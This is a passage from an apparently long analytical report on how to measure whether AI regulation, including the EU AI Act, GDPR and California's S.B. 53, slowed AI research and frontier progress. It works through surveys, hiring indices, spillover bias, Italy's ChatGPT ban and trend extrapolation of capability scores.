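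Questions about past behaviour are more informative. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, and 60% said they had not. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, an opinion piece that favours rethinking the AI Act, appears to cite the same survey, of more than 1,000 firms. Nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays, and 60% reported delayed access to frontier models.

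That last figure and GovAI's finding that only 11% of releases reached the EU late or never can both be true. The survey counts developers and GovAI counts models, so most developers can have experienced a delay even if most models arrived on time. For example, if a developer wanted to use eight models and each had an independent 11% chance of delay, the chance of at least one delay would be 61%.

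An intentions survey is most useful when researchers return to the same companies later to see which ones left. If 14 had considered leaving and 2 did, researchers would know roughly how far to discount the next survey. They should also ask a matched group of American start-ups about their moves, because some European companies would have left for better funding even without an AI law.

### Job adverts, career profiles and new offices

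Job adverts show what employers are looking for, often weeks or months before anyone starts work. But one advert can lead to ten hires or none, and a company may list the same post in London, Paris and Zurich. Labs can also recruit senior researchers through personal contacts without advertising, so adverts are probably least reliable for tracking the most important hires.

Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show jobs that people have actually taken and can reveal moves between countries. But people write their own profiles, and may update them late or start calling ordinary software work "AI" when the label becomes fashionable. An announcement of a new office gives a clear date and city but often omits the number of researchers, and an office that sells software can look the same in the news as one that trains models.

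Total employment can hide a loss of research, because a rule may itself create jobs. Suppose a lab's European office changes as follows:

| Type of post | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 40 | 36 |
| Compliance and legal | 5 | 14 |
| Sales and support | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 68 |

The office has grown by 13% while its research staff has shrunk by 10%. To separate research staff from other staff, researchers should classify posts by the duties listed in the advert or profile rather than by job title, since a "policy engineer" might write filters for a model or prepare documents for a regulator. People who test models for dangerous abilities need their own category because the same tests can be both research and a legal duty. Two people should classify a sample independently, as with the causes of release delays.

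Using a ready-made hiring index avoids this work but loses information. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, publishes a widely used index, based on LinkedIn data, that measures the growth of AI hiring relative to the growth of all hiring. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, point out that the index can rise either because AI hiring grew or because overall hiring fell. For example, if AI hires stay at 100 while all hires fall from 10,000 to 8,000, AI's share rises by a quarter. OECD.AI does not publish the two counts, so users cannot tell which one changed.

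The median index across 27 European countries was positive from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. This timing doesn't show whether the AI Act had any effect. The index began to fall in the year the Act was proposed and to recover in the year it entered into force, so both critics and supporters of the Act could cite it. European hiring in general also cooled in 2022 and 2023.

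The index also changes between downloads. Bertamini and colleagues compared two copies covering the same 208 combinations of country and year. The index was positive for 200 of them in one copy but only 119 in the other, so the direction of change differed in at least 81. Researchers should keep a dated copy of the data and repeat the analysis on a later one.

Small countries can also dominate the results. When Bertamini and colleagues related the index to employment growth in 24 countries, the result depended so heavily on Estonia and a few others that the sample was equivalent to only about 2.3 equally informative countries. Their estimate was 0.47 percentage points of employment growth, below the minimum detectable effect, which was between 0.70 and 2.13 points depending on how they counted. A study of the AI Act with the same index would face the same problem, though theirs was not about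 regulation.

Migration figures have a similar weakness because OECD.AI gives them per 10,000 LinkedIn members. In a country with 200,000 members, the figure falls by 2 when a team of 40 people leaves. That drop could reflect a serious loss to the country or the closure of a single office.

Headcounts give every researcher equal weight, but employers value some far more than others. *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity* (Liu, Moshirian and colleagues) cites reports that Meta offered individual researchers as much as $200 million in 2025. Losing a few such people could matter more than losing a hundred others, but it would barely change a hiring index.

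### When government support looks like harm

Liu and colleagues used patents to follow individual AI inventors in 42 countries from 2006 to 2019. Few inventors moved between countries, so the study mainly compares what they produced in the same country before and after its government adopted its first national AI policy. These policies were meant to promote AI through research grants, fellowships and computing infrastructure, though some also included guidance on ethics and data.

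Because countries adopted their policies in different years, the study compares each adopting country only with countries that had not yet adopted a policy or never did. This avoids using countries that already had a policy as the comparison for later adopters. The study also fits a separate constant for each inventor, which removes lasting differences in talent between inventors.

| Outcome after the first AI policy, relative to comparison inventors | Effect |
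|---|---|
| AI patents per inventor | −9% |
| Patents weighted by later citations | −37.5% |
| Number of novel patents | +3.4% |
| Share of patents that were novel | +2.8 percentage points |

The inventors' output still rose, but more slowly than in the comparison countries. Liu and colleagues think public money encouraged riskier projects, which take longer and fail more often. The gap began to narrow after about three years. By the eighth year, inventors in countries with a policy produced more patents in the most-cited 1% than the comparison group did, but still fewer patents overall.

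The explanation is plausible but not certain. The study counts a patent as novel if no closely similar one appeared in the same year, but such a patent could also contain an idea that nobody else found useful. Patents counted as novel were about 30% more likely to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited. A placebo test supports a link with AI policy, since the effects on patents outside AI were much smaller and not significant. In a second placebo test, the researchers gave countries random policy dates, and only about 3% of the runs produced a comparable fall.

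A policy's effect on patents per inventor can also differ from its effect on a country's total. If a policy doubled the number of AI inventors and each produced 9% fewer patents, the total would still rise by 82%.

Timing matters most for a study of regulation, because the EU introduced support and rules in the same years. Support alone is associated here with several years of lower measured output, so a researcher who found fewer patents per inventor after 2021 might blame the AI Act for a decline that came from a shift to harder projects. Both output and novelty fell in some European countries, and Liu and colleagues suggest regulation and guidance as a possible reason, but their sample ends before the Commission proposed the Act.

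### From lost funding to slower progress

Money and staff are inputs to AI research, and a country can lose some of both without affecting the world's best models. The estimated $1.6 billion a year in investment lost to GDPR equals only 0.6% of the $258.7 billion that AI companies raised worldwide in 2025, even though the estimate covers start-ups of every kind. If American investors spent the money at home instead, total investment worldwide did not change.

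Suppose a rule costs a single European lab 13% of its funding, its training compute falls by the same proportion, and training methods become six times as efficient each year. The lab's delay is then roughly ln(1 ÷ 0.87) ÷ ln 6 = 0.08 years, or about four weeks. The rule would delay frontier progress by that much only if the lab led the field.

Such a calculation assumes that every lab gets slightly less money. The GDPR study found a larger fall in the number of rounds than in the amount, which suggests that some start-ups got nothing while others raised as much as before. If a start-up never opens, leading labs can't adopt the methods it would have published, and funding totals don't include that loss. To estimate the effect on how fast the frontier advances, researchers would have to find out where the missing money and people went. If they went to an American lab with more chips, the frontier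 may even have moved faster, but if they left AI, the world has less AI research.

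## Correcting for labs that operate across borders

Comparisons between countries assume that one country's rule leaves outcomes in the others unchanged, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. When a researcher or an investment moves from a regulated country to the comparison country, that assumption fails, and difference-in-differences counts the move twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other. The assumption was plausible for Card and Krueger, because restaurants in Pennsylvania did not have to pay New Jersey's minimum wage. It is much less plausible for an AI lab with headquarters in San Francisco, researchers in London, data centres in Texas and customers in Paris and Tokyo. The lab usually sells all its customers the same model, so a rule made in Brussels can change what people use in Tokyo.

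### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose two regions would each produce 100 units of AI research a year without a rule. In one case, a rule in one region reduces its output to 90, and 4 of the 10 lost units move to the comparison region. In the other case, a lab with teams in both regions applies one region's rule everywhere, and output falls to 95 in both.

| | Some work moves | Lab applies the rule everywhere |
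|---|---|---|
| Regulated region | 100 → 90 | 100 → 95 |
| Comparison region | 100 → 104 | 100 → 95 |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | −10 − 4 = −14 | −5 − (−5) = 0 |
| True effect on the regulated region | −10 | −5 |
| True effect on the world | −6 | −10 |

The comparison finds a large effect in the first case and none in the second, although the world lost more research in the second.

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that spillover onto the comparison group always biases the estimate in the opposite direction to the spillover. He recommends separating out the places near enough to be affected by the policy and using only more distant ones for comparison. The choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion, as it may have done in two studies of whether Empowerment Zones, an American scheme that encourages businesses to locate in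 poor neighbourhoods, reduced poverty. One found a significant reduction when it compared the zones with rejected applicants, which were usually far away. The other found no significant effect, but its comparison areas were within 1,000 feet of a zone and may have benefited from the scheme too.

An AI lab's exposure to a regulation depends on its commercial ties to the regulated market rather than its geographical distance from it. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024), a study of traffic to 6,387 websites, uses only non-EU users of non-EU websites as its comparison group. The equivalent for AI would be a lab with no European customers or staff, and there are few of these near the frontier. Even such a lab might be affected through its business partners. Microsoft requires all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial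 Intelligence* (2022), and large clients have pressed Australian firms with no EU customers to do the same. Butts's remedy does not work if a policy affects everyone.

*Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that synthetic control can make the error larger when spillovers fall on the countries with the most weight. In the GDPR test by Tomić and Dragičević, the US made up 70% of the synthetic EU. If a rule raised the American outcome by 4 units and did not affect the other ten donor countries, a simple average of all eleven would be 0.4 units too high, but the synthetic EU would be 2.8 units too high.

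The likely direction of the error depends on what the rule applies to. A lab can escape a limit on data centres by building them elsewhere, so a comparison between countries will tend to overstate the worldwide loss. The EU AI Act applies to systems used in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so moving researchers abroad does not avoid it. A lab can leave the European market, make a European version or follow the Act everywhere, in which last case the comparison will understate the loss.

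### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Users can also get around a national rule. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block later that month, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a code-sharing site. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the share of Italians releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Italians also searched Google much more for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, and their use of Tor bridges, which disguise a connection to an anonymous network, rose by roughly a tenth.

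The estimated fall of one half is fragile. Only about 2.4% of these programmers released anything on a typical day, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 9% to about 91%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) later replaced the paper. It used data on over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison group and counted a wider range of work over four business days. It found no significant effect on overall output, with an interval from about 4% lower to 9% higher. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, remained available throughout.

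The increase in circumvention appears in both versions, and it makes any measured effect smaller. If a ban reduces output by 10% among people who lose access, but 30% of users keep access through a VPN, average output falls by only 7%. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, limits this problem by using only the first week. But a short window covers the days when people are spending time looking for a way round the ban. The original paper suggested that this search caused the fall in releases. If so, the fall measured the effect of a sudden interruption rather than the value of ChatGPT.

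### Ranking firms by exposure

Researchers can rank firms by how much they depend on the regulated market, instead of grouping them by whether they are based in a regulated country. If a European rule is costly, it should hurt a firm that sells half its output in Europe more than one that sells 5% there, even if both are American.

The study of 61 countries that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite used this design. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, took trade data from 2010 and calculated the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU. The GDPR variable is

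exposure = share of output sold to the EU × D

where D is 1 from 2018 and 0 before. The regression includes a constant for each firm and another for each combination of country, broad sector and year. It therefore asks whether, for example, Mexican firms in more exposed industries did worse after 2018 than Mexican firms in less exposed industries of the same broad sector.

The working paper's estimates, an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales, are for a firm with average exposure, which sold only 6.5% of its output to the EU. If those sales were as profitable as the rest, leaving the EU market would have reduced the firm's profits by about 6.5%, less than the estimated 8% fall from staying. One-off compliance costs could explain the larger fall, but so could other shocks to trade with Europe, such as Brexit.

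The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), no longer contains the two figures. It drops EU firms, counts only sales to consumers, and controls for economic conditions in the European industries that each firm's industry trades with.

| | 2022 working paper | 2024 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 61, including EU members | 31, all outside the EU |
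| Profits, all firms | −8% | −1.2%, not significant |
| Sales, all firms | −2% | +1.6%, not significant |
| Profits, technology firms | Large fall at small firms, no significant change at large ones | −2.1% |
| Sales, technology firms | No significant change | +0.4%, not significant |

The two columns use different units. The newer estimates give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which for technology firms is about 5 percentage points of output. Technology firms' profits had begun to fall by 2017, as firms prepared for the law, and the fall was no longer significant from 2019. Frey and Presidente do not necessarily attribute the fall to the law, because exposure to Europe may be related to something else that affected profits. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen still quoted the older figures in April 2026, two years after the revision.

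The GDPR study gives every firm in the same industry and country the same exposure value, so an American software company with no European customers gets the same value as one that sells mainly to Europe. To apply the design to AI labs, researchers would need each lab's own share of revenue from the EU, measured before the lab could react to the rule.

Even with those data, the design measures only the part of the effect that varies with exposure. If a rule takes 4% of every lab's research time, plus 1% for each 10 percentage points of revenue from Europe, a lab with 10% of its revenue there loses 5% and a lab with 30% loses 7%. Comparing the two shows a difference of 2 points and implies losses of 1% and 3%, missing the 4% that both labs share. Worldwide compliance could easily create such a shared loss, since redesigning a model takes the same work however many Europeans use it. There are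 also too few frontier labs for a precise estimate, and a less exposed lab may gain customers from a more exposed one, which exaggerates the difference between them.

### Comparing products within one firm

A company's regulated and unregulated products share its managers, funding and chips, so comparing them removes many other influences. Comparing a company's sales across regions works the same way. Quan (2023), in *Tracing Out International Data Flow*, found that the EU's share of sales by data-intensive American firms fell by 8% after the GDPR. For a firm that made 25% of its sales in the EU, that means a fall to 23%. But the share would not have changed if the GDPR had reduced sales by the same percentage everywhere, and it could also have fallen because sales in the US grew faster.

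Comparing products within a lab is difficult mainly because teams share staff. Suppose a lab has 50 engineers on a regulated product and 50 on an unregulated one. After a rule takes effect, it moves 5 engineers from the unregulated product to do compliance work on the regulated one. The regulated product progresses as before, while the unregulated one slows by 10%. Comparing the two would make regulation look helpful, although the lab is making less progress overall.

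Adding a second lab or country, as in the triple-difference design for investment, does not solve this. *Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) shows that the triple difference is wrong whenever spillover reaches one of its comparison groups. The paper studies tax credits for certain industries in the ports of Campania, in southern Italy, with similar firms in Sicily as the comparison. The credits raised employment by 6.8% in the targeted industries and by 3.8% in other industries nearby. The usual triple difference would subtract the second figure from the first and give an effect of about 3%.

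The alternative model estimates both effects, but it assumes that spillovers stay within the region that has the policy. Sicily could serve as the unaffected region for Campania, but there may be no unaffected region for a rule that labs apply worldwide.

### World totals and bounds

Adding up all regions removes the double counting. Moving 4 units of research from one region to another does not change the world total, so the total in the first example falls by the correct amount, from 200 to 194. In the second example it falls to 190.

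It is hard to know that the total would otherwise have been 200, because a world total has no comparison group. The 6 missing units are only 3% of the total, which could easily vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons. The total also does not measure frontier pace, because the missing units may not have come from the leading labs.

If researchers cannot measure the spillover, they can report the range of effects that plausible spillovers would imply. Let c be the change that the rule caused in the comparison region. With two regions and parallel trends,

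effect on the regulated region = estimate + c

effect on the world = estimate + 2c

In the first example, c is +4 and the effect on the world is −14 + 8 = −6. In the second, c is −5 and the effect is 0 − 10 = −10. A researcher who has only the estimate of −14 can try several values of c:

| What happened in the comparison region | c | Regulated region | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gained all the lost work | +7 | −7 | 0 |
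| It gained 40% of the lost work | +4 | −10 | −6 |
| Nothing | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| It lost 5 units through worldwide compliance | −5 | −19 | −24 |

If relocation is the only possible spillover and work is equally productive everywhere, the world lost between 0 and 14 units. If labs may also have applied the rule worldwide, the comparison alone puts no upper limit on the loss. This matters most when an estimate is close to zero, because a rule that every lab follows everywhere gives an estimate of zero however much it slows them.

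Researchers therefore need separate evidence about the comparison region to get a useful range. For example, if labs' records showed that this region lost at most 5 units, the world's loss would be between 0 and 24 units. Allowing for random noise would widen the range further.

### Have labs followed European and Californian rules worldwide?

Companies that sell in the EU sometimes apply its standards everywhere, because one product is cheaper to make than two. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* calls this the de facto Brussels effect, using Bradford's term for the worldwide influence of EU rules.

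There is at least one direct example in AI. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports a notice on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, from the publisher of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. The publisher had deprecated both models, partly to simplify its range and partly to prepare for the AI Act. Because users everywhere download from the same page, this European rule also affected people outside Europe.

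Such cases seem uncommon, or at least rarely documented. Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million description pages on the site, or 0.033%, mention the Act in a relevant way. Most of those make a short statement about compliance or responsibility, and some only tell users in the EU that European law applies to them, which takes the developer almost no effort. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that companies may deal with compliance elsewhere, so the lack of a mention does not show that they ignore the Act.

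A more widely reported figure is that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. It comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which Hajdari (2026) describes in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. But only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of that group cited the Act, so the 47% represents about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them may sell in the EU and have to comply anyway. Citing a law also does not show that a company changed its products, in Europe or elsewhere.

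Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for the public sector. Signatories' models scored 27.6, only slightly higher than the others' 26.3, and the signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs.

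Labs were already doing much of what the code requires. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found precedents for many of its safety measures. A lab that tests all its models for dangerous abilities today may look as if it is applying European law worldwide, even though the drafters partly based the rules on what the lab already did.

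The same is true of California's S.B. 53, a law signed in September 2025 that covers the most powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that such state laws succeeded when they stayed close to industry practice. It says they resemble the European code because the same companies and experts had worked together for years, rather than because of a Brussels effect. A lab would struggle to follow S.B. 53 only in California, because the safety framework it must publish covers how it assesses a model's risks, and those risks are much the same wherever people use the model.

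These laws also affect the comparison group. Both the European code and S.B. 53 require developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce severe risks. A comparison of Europe with the US can therefore measure only the effect of Europe's additional requirements. According to CSIS, the EU's rules cover more models and a wider range of harms.

Other companies have made separate European versions. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. Meta likewise offers a pared-down assistant in Europe. According to Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, labs must also choose between writing a safety report for Europe alone and writing one that regulators elsewhere could use too.

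Labs can make separate versions more easily for some rules than for others. A lab can remove a feature in Europe with little effect on users elsewhere, but excluding some personal data from training changes the model itself, and training a second model is expensive. Researchers should therefore expect more worldwide compliance with rules on training than with rules on features, and use a wider range for c when they study rules on training.

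To measure relocation, researchers would need to record where each research team worked and where each large training run took place, before and after a rule. The survey in which start-ups said they might leave the EU recorded only their intentions. Company headquarters, which Epoch AI's database uses, are a poor substitute because a start-up that registers in Delaware may keep all its engineers in Berlin.

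## Extrapolating the trend from before the rule

Researchers have no unregulated group to compare with the AI frontier. The leading American labs are under much the same rules, and Chinese labs face export controls and rules of their own. Researchers therefore have to compare progress at the frontier with its own past. They fit a trend to the years before a rule, extend it past the rule's date, and treat the extension as the counterfactual, meaning the progress that would have occurred without the rule. Statisticians call this method an interrupted time series.

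### Level and slope

The usual equation fits one straight line before the rule and another after it:

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × (t − T) × D(t) + ε(t)

Y is the capability score of a model released at time t, in years, and T is the date of the rule. D equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

- a, the level of the trend at the start of the data
- b, the slope before the rule, in points a year
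- c, the sudden change in level at the rule's date
- d, the change in slope after that date
- ε, the distance of each model from the line

The estimated effect s years after the rule is c + d × s. If the frontier advances by 15 ECI points a year, a two-month halt to all frontier work makes c −2.5 and d zero. A rule that permanently cuts progress to 12 points a year makes c zero and d −3. A rule that did both would put the frontier 5.5 points behind after one year and 8.5 after two.

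The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the rule, which is a stronger assumption than parallel trends. If a new training technique spreads everywhere, difference-in-differences subtracts its effect, because the comparison group improves too. An interrupted time series has no comparison group, so c and d include the effects of every other change that happened around the same date.

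### Several curves fit the same past

The trend before the rule may not have been a straight line. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code. The curves were a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, two separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and five that accelerate in different ways.

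A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the curve's prediction error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

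Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, the pair of separate lines did best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up would be hard to detect.

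Several accelerating curves did about as well as the winner on any one measure, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This is the more important finding for a study of regulation, because curves that fit the past similarly well can give very different forecasts. The four invented curves below describe an index that stands at 150 when a rule takes effect. Suppose the index reaches 180 two years later.

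| Curve | 2 years before | 1 year before | At the rule | 1 year after | 2 years after | Apparent effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | +10 |
| Quadratic | 130 | 137.5 | 150 | 167.5 | 190 | −10 |
| Exponential | 128.2 | 137.3 | 150 | 167.8 | 192.8 | −12.8 |
| Hyperbolic | 130 | 138 | 150 | 170 | 210 | −30 |

Before the rule, the curves are never more than 2.7 points apart, so scattered scores from a handful of models could not show which curve is right. Two years after the rule, the curves are 40 points apart. A score of 180 at that point would suggest that the rule sped up progress if the trend is extrapolated as a straight line, but that it slowed progress severely if the trend is extrapolated as a hyperbola, which here reaches infinity four years after the rule.

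Testing predictions on unseen data narrows the choice of curve, but only for predictions as far ahead as those tested. The curve that predicts best six months ahead may do badly at two years, which is closer to how long a rule takes to affect finished models. A study should therefore report the estimated effect under every curve that passes the test. If the sign of the effect differs between curves, the trend alone cannot show whether the rule slowed progress.

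### Where to put the break

Some studies search for the date at which a bend in the trend would best fit the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used this method to date a bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast. Such a search is more likely than a test at a single date to find an apparent break in pure noise. Researchers studying a rule should therefore fix the date, or a short list of dates, before looking at the scores.

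A real break in the trend can have a cause other than the rule. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a page of notes on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw argues that public information largely explains the bend in OpenAI's curve. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated improvements together, with much more computing power available. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

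If gw is right, neither slope is a good baseline. If a lab makes no progress for two years and three years' worth in the third, its average pace has not changed, but the first slope predicts no progress and the second predicts three times the normal amount. A rule introduced at the end of the flat stretch would seem to speed progress up greatly, and one introduced at the end of the steep stretch would seem to slow it down.

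The bend also depends on the measure, since the ECI shows no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR published on 5 December to explain the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens, an ability that next-token loss does not capture.

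A small change in the chosen date can more than double a result. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and calculated how much the model had steepened the trend on its own version of the ECI. It tried two breakpoints, at the releases of earlier Claude models:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 times |
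| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 times |

An error in one score would hardly change the slope before the break, which is based on years of data, but it could change the slope after the break much more, because that slope is based on only a few months. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are 61 days apart, so if Mythos Preview's score were 2 points too high, a line between them would be too steep by 12 points a year. With the same error, a line from Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, would be too steep by only about 5 points a year.

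The next model cast doubt on the steeper figure. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored about 1 point above a line fitted to Anthropic's earlier models, which is within the usual error. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the same line. One unusually strong model may have raised the level of the trend (c) without changing its slope (d), and researchers cannot tell a change in level from a change in slope until several later models have come out.

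### Did the EU's duties speed up AI?

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A naive way to estimate their effect is to take the models on Epoch AI's list that set a new ECI record when released, fit one line to those from before that date and another to the eight from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, and compare the slopes. If the baseline starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, the slope rises from 11.9 points a year to 16.7, which would suggest that the Act sped up frontier progress by 40%.

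The same calculation with two other starting points gives different answers:

| First model in the baseline | Models before | Slope before | Slope after | Change in slope | Estimated effect by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 10 | 11.9 | 16.7 | +40% | +5.3 points |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 9 | 18.0 | 16.7 | −7% | −4.1 points |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 5 | 14.4 | 16.7 | +16% | +0.2 points |

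Leaving out one model, GPT-4, turns the 40% acceleration into a slight slowdown. The frontier rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so including that year flattens the old trend. If the trend starts just after that year, it depends heavily on the 6.6-point jump in the twelve weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130.

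None of the three estimates is a plausible effect of the Act. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began, so OpenAI had obviously trained it earlier. If the hypothetical Californian lab, which takes 180 days to finish each model, had started one just before the duties began, its first release planned entirely under the duties would have come almost 13 months later, in late August 2026, after the last model in the comparison. Labs could have changed their plans in anticipation of the duties, but that would have affected the baseline too.

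A placebo test adds to the doubt. It uses the baseline that starts in September 2024 and moves the break to 1 December 2025, when no duty under the Act began. The slope still rises at the break, from about 12.6 points a year to 16.7. This increase of about a third is twice the increase found at the real date.

### What else was changing

Reasoning models account for most of the naive result. They arrived in September 2024, almost a year before the duties began, so the first baseline combines a slower period without them and a faster period with them, while the later period includes only the faster progress. Starting the baseline in September 2024 removes this problem but leaves only five models for fitting the line. With that baseline, the rate rises from 14.4 points a year to 16.7, an increase smaller than its standard error of about 2.5.

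Computing power is harder to account for. Training compute that grows by the same factor every year is already part of the old trend, so only a change in its growth rate causes a departure from that trend. Labs also began to use far more compute to run models at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI notes that this increase, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the reasoning itself all came within a few months of each other, so researchers cannot tell from the record how much each contributed.

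Adding training compute to the regression, so that it compares models that used similar amounts, can fix the estimate if compute changed for reasons unrelated to the rule. But if the rule itself reduced compute, as chip export controls should, the regression removes the effect the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a rule halves a lab's compute and its next model scores 5 points lower as a result. That score is normal for a model trained with the smaller amount of compute, so the estimated effect is zero.

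AI has also begun to speed up AI research. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

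The main figures come from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only random noise in one version of the analysis. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a more useful warning, because a study of a rule would face the same choices about the analysis.

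METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), informal polls at the company put the speed-up from AI as high as 12 times, but METR gave them little weight. The company also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

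This uncertainty carries over to any estimate of a rule's effect. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused all of the increase, other causes had no net effect. If AI caused half of the increase, the pace without the other causes would have been 1.45 times the old one, so they raised it by 31%. An estimate that credits a rule with whatever AI did not cause could therefore range from no effect to a large speedup.

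A real slowdown could go undetected in the same way. Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace of progress just as a rule takes effect, and the rule cuts that doubled pace by 20%. Progress then runs at 1.6 times its old pace, so an interrupted time series shows a 60% acceleration from the date the rule began, even though the rule prevented a fifth of the progress that would otherwise have happened.

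Some commentators doubt that AI assistance is the main cause. A post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a LessWrong page, separates the ECI record by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when its coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. The writer suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

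Looking at each lab's trend separately also helps check whether a rule caused a slowdown. The Act's duties began on the same day for every developer, so a slowdown they caused should appear in several labs' records after that day, allowing for their different schedules. If two companies' trends break a year apart, that suggests causes within each company. Separating the labs does not provide an unregulated comparison group, but it can show when a change in the combined frontier trend came from a single lab.

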